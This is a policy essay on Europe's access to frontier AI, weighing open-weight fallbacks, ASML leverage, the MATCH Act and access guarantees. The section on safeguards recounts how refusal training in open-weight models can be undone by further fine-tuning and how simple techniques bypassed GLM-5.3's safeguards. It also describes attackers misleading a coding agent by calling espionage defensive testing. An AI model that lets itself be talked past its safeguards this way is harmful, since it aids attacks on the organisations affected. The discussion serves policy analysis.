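A model that could write a good enough discharge letter in June can still do so in December. The same is true of translation, searching records and much routine programming. Woodward and Rogoyski add some defensive cyber work to this list, such as sorting through security logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first.

The lag between open and closed models matters more when a defender has to find a flaw before an attacker does. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. The organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. European defenders with only open models would lose that head start, because criminals could download each new model as soon as they could.

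A European agency that relied on open models could face attackers using better ones, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing model "a floor, not parity". In 2025 Anthropic found that a Chinese state-backed group had used the company's closed coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations, after telling the model that the work was defensive testing.

A lag also hurts research, because the first team to make a discovery usually gets the patent or the publication. In Amazon's comparison, Fable 5.2 solved about twice as many science tasks as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A European drug company that lost its closed models for six months could keep working, but a rival in Boston might test the same idea first.

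### Who will publish the next one?

A downloaded model improves only if its owner trains it further, so a European fallback needs a new release every year or so. The most capable open models now come mainly from China. Kaltheuner and Saari argue that even if open models caught up with closed ones, users would still depend on a few companies to release them under genuinely open licences. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed, so a European cloud company would have to check the terms before selling access.

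Beijing could also stop its companies from publishing their models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think it might do so if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Amazon's entry reduces this risk because Amazon has commercial reasons to publish. It earns money when customers run Ergo on its cloud, and its technology chief said there was no competitive American open model. But the US government could just as easily stop Amazon from publishing Ergo's successor. Mistral's Large 4 avoids both risks, but it is weaker.

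In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the reaction. In a letter, 179 start-up founders and companies asked Washington to regulate dangerous uses rather than the publication of models. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models is fragile. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, took the opposite side in Washington that week.

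American restrictions on Chinese models could affect Europe even if they applied only to American companies. Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, is American, and so are the cloud providers that many European firms would use to run them. A hospital group that already had the weights and a server in Frankfurt would be much less exposed, though it might struggle to get later versions.

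### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Open weights let users examine and adapt a model in ways a closed service does not. A hospital can train it on German medical terms, and researchers can study its internal workings, as one of AISI's teams does. But nobody can read a trillion parameters the way a programmer reads source code, so having the weights does not guarantee that anyone will find a hidden fault.

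Anthropic could detect the spying campaign because the group used a closed model, whereas no developer can monitor copies that run on private machines. AISI adds that people who have the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. One way is to train it further on examples in which it complies.

Some attackers may not need to do that. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with the developer of GLM-5.3, but the British and American testers found a similar weakness in Kimi K3. The problem extends to biology, where CAISI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 blocked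 fewer sensitive questions than American models did.

Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Epoch AI reports that, in an experiment, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Faster updates would give attackers less time, but old hospital equipment is often hard to update.

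This danger comes from publishing the model, and the hospital adds almost nothing to it by running one, because criminals can download the same file whether or not Europeans use it. This matters for EU policy because the Commission plans to make its EUROPA model open source. EUROPA is unlikely to be especially dangerous with a sixtieth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. But if Europe did reach the frontier, a promise to publish its models would conflict with the safeguards it asks of American developers.

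The AI Office cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so it has to act before the weights are released. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American testers published their findings on 23 July, which shows that a basic assessment can be done in that time. If the AI Office found a serious problem before the release, it could demand changes as a condition of staying on the European market. Moonshot might still publish the weights in China, and copies would soon reach Europe, but a developer that wants European customers would have a reason to wait.

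## What could Europe bargain with?

Europe's best bargaining asset is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips. An embargo would be a poor way to use it, because the harm would reach American AI companies slowly while ASML lost nearly all its sales. Europe could gain more by asking for something in return for cooperation that the United States already wants. It could ask for safeguards as well as access to models, but a promise of access is hard to enforce because the US government can cancel it with one letter.

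An asset gives Europe leverage only if withholding it would hurt the other side soon enough to matter, without hurting Europe more than it would accept. Someone in Europe must also have the power to withhold it.

| Asset | Who could withhold it | How soon it would hurt the US | Main cost to Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's machines and servicing | The Dutch government | A year or so for new machines, sooner for servicing | ASML's sales and American retaliation |
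| The European market | The Commission and most EU governments | At once, but less if chips are scarce | Losing the models |
| Industrial data and customers | Thousands of companies | Slowly | Lower productivity |
| Sites and power for data centres | National and local authorities | After a year or more | Less computing power in Europe |
| Researchers | The researchers themselves | Over years | Restricting people's freedom to move |

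### ASML's machines

Only ASML makes EUV machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. The machines cost more than $380 million each and contain mirrors from the German company Zeiss. European companies are also strong in other parts of chipmaking, though they have more rivals there. Moës and colleagues credit the Dutch company ASM International with about 55% of the market for equipment that deposits films one layer of atoms at a time, and Austria's EV Group with 56% of the market for wafer bonding.

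*L'Europe détient la clef de la course à l'IA* ("Europe holds the key to the AI race"; Leicht, 2026) argues that Europe gets a bad deal from ASML's monopoly on EUV machines. The United States uses the resulting chips to build powerful AI, Taiwan gains security from hosting the factories, and ASML sells no EUV machines in Europe.

An embargo would take a long time to hurt. ASML sells about forty EUV machines a year, so a three-month halt would hold back ten, and the installed ones would keep working. A chipmaker needs months to install a machine and about three more to make a chip, so American data centres might not face a shortage for a year. Refusing to service installed machines would hurt sooner, but at first mostly in Taiwan and South Korea.

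Stopping all ASML sales outside Europe would hurt the company from the first week, holding up about €600 million in revenue a week. Casteels (2026) reports in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* that less than 1% of ASML's 2025 revenue of more than €32 billion came from Europe. Ward-Jackson adds in *The Limits of Leverage* that ASML stays ahead partly by working closely with its leading customers, so even a threat to cut them off could weaken it. The Netherlands also relies on the United States for cloud services, financial infrastructure and military protection, all of which Washington could bring into the dispute.

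Export control is a national power in the EU, so the Dutch government licenses ASML's exports and the Commission could not order an embargo. Germany would struggle to impose one through Zeiss, because goods like Zeiss's normally move freely within the EU. American rules also bind ASML. The Foreign Direct Product Rule lets Washington control products made abroad with American technology, and an ASML division in San Diego develops and builds the light source for every EUV machine. In 2019 and 2023 the Dutch government restricted ASML's sales to China under American pressure.

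Some people hope ASML could give Europe a say over AI development. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if*, argued that nobody could build GPT-6 without the EU's implicit consent. That leverage is of little use unless someone is prepared to withdraw consent, and no European government had tried to stop GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI released it in September 2026.

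### A price for Dutch cooperation

The US Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling advanced chipmaking tools to China. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to the allies' companies. Lawmakers put the text into both drafts of the annual defence bill on 8 December, according to Stan (2026), in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*. The Act would also require licences for servicing machines in Chinese-owned factories, and would expire after five years.

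The Dutch foreign ministry called US measures to curb ASML's exports "unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year, roughly €10 billion, though the US bill would affect only part of that.

Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* points out that Europe has influence over several chokepoints on which American strategy depends. If Washington wants Dutch help to keep chipmaking machines out of China, Europe can ask for something in return. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *The Fab is Not Enough* (2026) proposes such a trade for chips, in which EU countries would align their export policies in exchange for access to foreign chip factories and priority in a crisis. In a similar deal for AI models, the Netherlands could match American export controls and the United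 States could promise not to cut off European users without notice.

The MATCH Act would weaken Europe's bargaining position, because Washington could impose its rules even if the Dutch refused. Dutch consent would still spare the United States a legal fight with an ally and make the controls easier to enforce. But Washington will have less reason to bargain for that consent once it has shown it can act without it, so Europe should negotiate before the 150 days run out. In the scenario in Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026), the Netherlands gives in to a similar American demand in 2028 and Europe gets nothing in return.

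EU governments would also have to agree on who pays. ASML would lose Chinese sales, while a hospital in Frankfurt and a bank in Madrid would gain access to frontier AI. The Dutch have little reason to accept that unless other members share the cost, including the cost of Chinese retaliation. CEPA's *From Washington to Veldhoven* reports that Europe has already felt such retaliation.

The EU could ask for safeguards in such a deal, such as giving the AI Office the results of American pre-release tests before Europeans use the model. But each safeguard it asked for would leave it less leverage to negotiate access.

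### Customers, factories and electricity

The AI Act's power over foreign developers rests on the size of the European market. Losing that market would immediately hurt a developer that had no other use for its chips. But Daan Juijn, who co-wrote *Europe 2031*, expects computing to become so scarce that American companies will have little incentive to keep serving Europe (Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*). For example, a developer earning €10 billion a year in the EU would lose all of that revenue by leaving if its chips then stood idle, but only €1 billion a year if it could sell 90% of the computing it had used for Europe elsewhere at the same price.

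The EU can also restrict American services through its Anti-Coercion Instrument. Using it requires a qualified majority of member governments and can take around six months, whereas the June cut-off lasted less than three weeks. The instrument also applies only when a foreign government is trying to force a policy choice on Europe, and the June order came with no demands.

Industrial data might be easier to trade. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht suggests that Germany could build industrial components powered by American AI in exchange for access to frontier models. He thinks German voters would accept this more readily than a plan to build models at home. Neither side would have to threaten the other, since American developers want industrial customers and European manufacturers want good models.

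Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for the EuroStack, thinks this would be a disaster. A model that runs inside a factory would take in the factory's trade secrets, prices, profit margins and correspondence, and a hyperscaler would process them. She argues in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026) that the profits go to whichever side has better alternatives, and that a factory has no alternatives once it depends on one model. She compares this with the app stores, where two companies set the terms for the makers of two million apps.

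Suppose a toolmaker's contract for an American model ends, and switching to another would cost €15 million. Over the next five years, the supplier could raise its price by almost €3 million a year before switching would save the toolmaker money. If the toolmaker had kept a second model ready and switching cost only €2 million, the supplier could raise its price by no more than €0.4 million a year.

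Caffarra is therefore right about the danger, but she overstates it when she says that no contract survives the passage of time. Companies regularly enforce long supply contracts. She also notes that open-weight models have narrowed the gap with American ones, which gives factories the alternative she says they would lack. The factories must keep that alternative working, and the EU cannot do it for them. The Commission also cannot withhold the data of Siemens or a small Bavarian toolmaker if the company wants to use it.

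Europe could also bargain with sites for data centres. Juijn and his co-authors want Europe to let American companies build tens of gigawatts of computing in return for access guarantees and European jurisdiction over the sites. At $38 billion per gigawatt, ten gigawatts would put $380 billion of equipment in Europe, and its owners would have good reason to lobby against cutting Europe off. Europe has about 5% of the world's computing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives the extreme case of a continent with half, which anyone would hesitate to cut off.

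Europe doesn't have much to offer yet. Its electricity is expensive, and Moës and colleagues report average waits of seven to ten years for a grid connection in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. The Nordic countries have cleaner power and cooler weather, but their governments would decide whether to use that advantage on behalf of the whole EU.

American equipment on European soil would be useful in a cut-off only if someone could run it. The developer could remotely delete a closed model from the servers, but could not remove the chips. A government could take control of the chips and run open-weight models on them instead, but taking control of an ally's property would be a drastic step.

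Talent is Europe's weakest bargaining asset, because a democracy cannot stop researchers from taking jobs abroad. CFG's *The Geopolitics of AGI* says Europe loses much of its top AI talent to better-funded American companies. Winning these researchers back would help Europe build and test models, but Europe could not credibly threaten to withhold their work from American companies they remain free to join.

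### Join the race, choose dependencies or drop out

The AI Office asked more than 100 experts how the EU could strengthen its position. According to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), they considered weaker models an imperfect substitute for frontier ones. They wanted Europe to secure access to frontier models from a position of strength by assessing its leverage, strengthening it, and working with trusted partners. They thought the next one to two years could be decisive, and ranked computing and the energy to power it as the most urgent needs.

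The published findings list market size, regulation, industry and parts of the AI stack as sources of leverage. They leave open who would use each one and what Europe would demand in return. The experts included European AI developers and investors, who would benefit from easier access to capital and computing. The Commission has not adopted the report as its official position.

*Europe 2031*, published on 11 June, one day before the order against Anthropic, is more specific and more alarming. In its scenario, an open model as capable as Mythos sets off a wave of ransomware attacks in 2027, the United States rations frontier AI by country in 2029, and by 2031 ASML is Europe's only remaining bargaining leverage. Besides data centres, it recommends a coalition of middle powers, more flexible labour markets with generous income support, a focus on robotics, and a positive vision of what AI could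 do for society.

The June order confirmed that Washington has the power to cut Europe off, but not that it will ration models as in the scenario. The fictional rationing comes from a shortage of computing and favours some allies over others, whereas the real order came from a security scare, cut off everyone and ended after eighteen days. The scenario still looked prescient after the order, and Jahangir notes that its authors had not expected such a restriction until 2029.

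Frederike Kaltheuner objects that the scenario shows only the harm from ignoring a real danger. A government can also commit itself to preparing for a danger that never arrives. In *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, Kaltheuner complains that the debate in Brussels moved within weeks from achieving sovereignty to obtaining American models on any terms. If Europe traded land, electricity and environmental rules for access to those models, and open-weight models then proved good enough, it would have given up too much.

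In *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* ("For selective technological sovereignty"), Anu Bradford (2026), who named the Brussels effect, seeks a middle course between the illusion of total independence and resignation to being a vassal. Alemanno (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency*, similarly defines sovereignty as the ability to choose one's dependencies, shape their terms and act with partners when someone threatens those terms. This approach is sensible, but governments will disagree about which dependencies to accept. France may want to keep a model developer, while the Netherlands has more reason to protect ASML.

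In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Jo Caudron argues that Europe should leave the frontier race and compete to make the best use of AI instead, relying on open-weight models for most tasks. He compares the best models to a Ferrari in Paris, where buses and cargo bikes are more useful. He also says more American computing in Europe would deepen the dependence that *Europe 2031* warns about.

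Caudron is right about routine work, but his argument is much weaker for cyber defence, where attackers may have frontier models. He replies that no superpower could use AI as a weapon without bringing down the world order, but a ransomware gang has no such reason for restraint.

These strategies are easier to combine than the papers suggest. Barczentewicz, in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, wants Europe to make others depend on it while reducing its own dependence. A tested open-weight fallback reduces Europe's dependence and also strengthens its negotiating position, because a buyer that can manage without a product for six months need not accept the first offer.

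### What could a guarantee of access contain?

A useful guarantee would need to say more than that Europe will have access to frontier AI. It could promise that

- Europeans get each new model on the same day as Americans;
- a withdrawal takes effect only after 90 days' notice;
- a fixed amount of computing in Europe serves European customers, even during a shortage;
- a secure European site holds a copy of the weights and may run it if the service stops.

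A developer could promise the first three in a contract, but the contract would not protect Europe against an American order like the one in June. Compensation might cover some of a customer's losses, but a company would not break export law to avoid paying it.

A promise from the US government would be better, though not much more durable. The Diffusion rule's preferences for close allies lasted four months before the next administration announced their repeal. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but it would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. It would also probably contain an exception for national security, the reason Washington gave in June.

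Europe could tie the guarantee to something it controls. For example, Dutch limits on ASML's sales to China could lapse automatically if the United States cut off European users. That would give the United States a reason not to cut them off, but under the MATCH Act, American rules would replace the Dutch limits. The link would work only if the United States agreed not to use those rules while the deal was in force, and it could break that promise too.

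A copy of the weights in Europe would give the most protection, because it would not depend on anyone keeping a promise. But it would be the hardest term to obtain. The weights are a developer's most valuable secret, a second copy gives thieves another target, and the transfer might need an American export licence. The copy would also lose value quickly. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, a free one would match the stored copy about half a year after its last update. Europe should therefore not give up much for it.

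Such a copy could also improve safeguards, if European testers could examine the model without its outer filters. The promise of same-day release could weaken safeguards, because the Commission would find it awkward to delay a model over a bad test result if the EU had traded away something valuable for first-day access.

### Bargaining as a group

*Europe 2031* calls for the Netherlands, Germany and France to form a small coalition with countries such as Britain, Norway, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Its members would use their positions in the supply chain to secure access or to demand safer models.

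Pooling demand alone would achieve little. On the rough estimate given earlier, European public buyers might provide about 1.7% of Anthropic's revenue. The combined economic output of Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea is about 60% of the EU's, so if their public sectors spent at the same rate, the whole group would provide less than 3%. Moës suggests adding countries such as Brazil. A larger group could get better prices and contract terms, but could hardly dictate how a developer trains its models.

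Europe could gain more leverage by pooling supply with South Korea. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, share the market for AI memory chips with America's Micron. Nvidia needs this memory for every AI chip it sells, so a halt in Korean deliveries could disrupt production within weeks or months, much faster than an embargo on ASML's machines. But South Korea relies on American troops for its defence, and Micron would willingly take the orders its Korean rivals gave up.

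Each member would also have a reason to leave. Washington could offer Japan early access to a new model if it stayed out of a joint demand. Britain's AI Security Institute has often tested American models before European agencies could, and the British government might not risk that early access to help ENISA. *Europe 2031* imagines even other EU members offering the Dutch little support.

In *The Future's Not Set*, Ward-Jackson thinks a coalition is worth trying anyway, because it would cost far less than a $500 billion joint project to build frontier models. If the coalition collapsed, governments would have found out that they could not work together before spending that much. If it lasted, its institutions could later run the larger project. So far, middle-power cooperation has mostly meant business deals, such as the Canadian company Cohere's takeover of Germany's Aleph Alpha in April,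 which both governments helped arrange. Fortune's *Cohere Aleph Alpha deal signals rise of AI middle powers* (2026) describes the takeover as part of a wider trend. The deal gives both countries a supplier but doesn't commit either to a common position against Washington.

A coalition could start with safety testing, which requires no threats. Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea all have government institutes for AI safety. If they and the AI Office divided up the tests and shared the results, a developer could deal with one group instead of five, and each government would learn more than its own staff could alone.

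### Manchester and Shenzhen

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Andy Burnham will use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The EU could help write the text because it belongs to the G20, as do the United States and China. It already has detailed rules to offer, and CFG's *AI Preparedness* recommends promoting the Code of Practice as a global baseline. However, the G20 works by consensus and cannot bind its members, and the compact's four subjects do not include access.

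The EU is not part of the talks between Washington and Beijing. Axios reported that the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control.

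An agreement between the United States and China could make AI safer for Europeans but reduce their access to it. In *Europe 2031*, the wave of ransomware attacks eases only when both countries ban open frontier models, which leaves Europe more dependent on closed American ones. A real ban would give the Frankfurt hospital fewer new models to fall back on, and the two countries could impose it without consulting the EU.

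Europe could be useful to both sides by helping to check that they keep their promises. CFG proposes that Europe develop ways to track AI hardware and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. ASML says it can account for every installed EUV machine through remote monitoring. This monitoring would help inspectors learn where advanced chips can be made, but it wouldn't show them what anyone trains on those chips.
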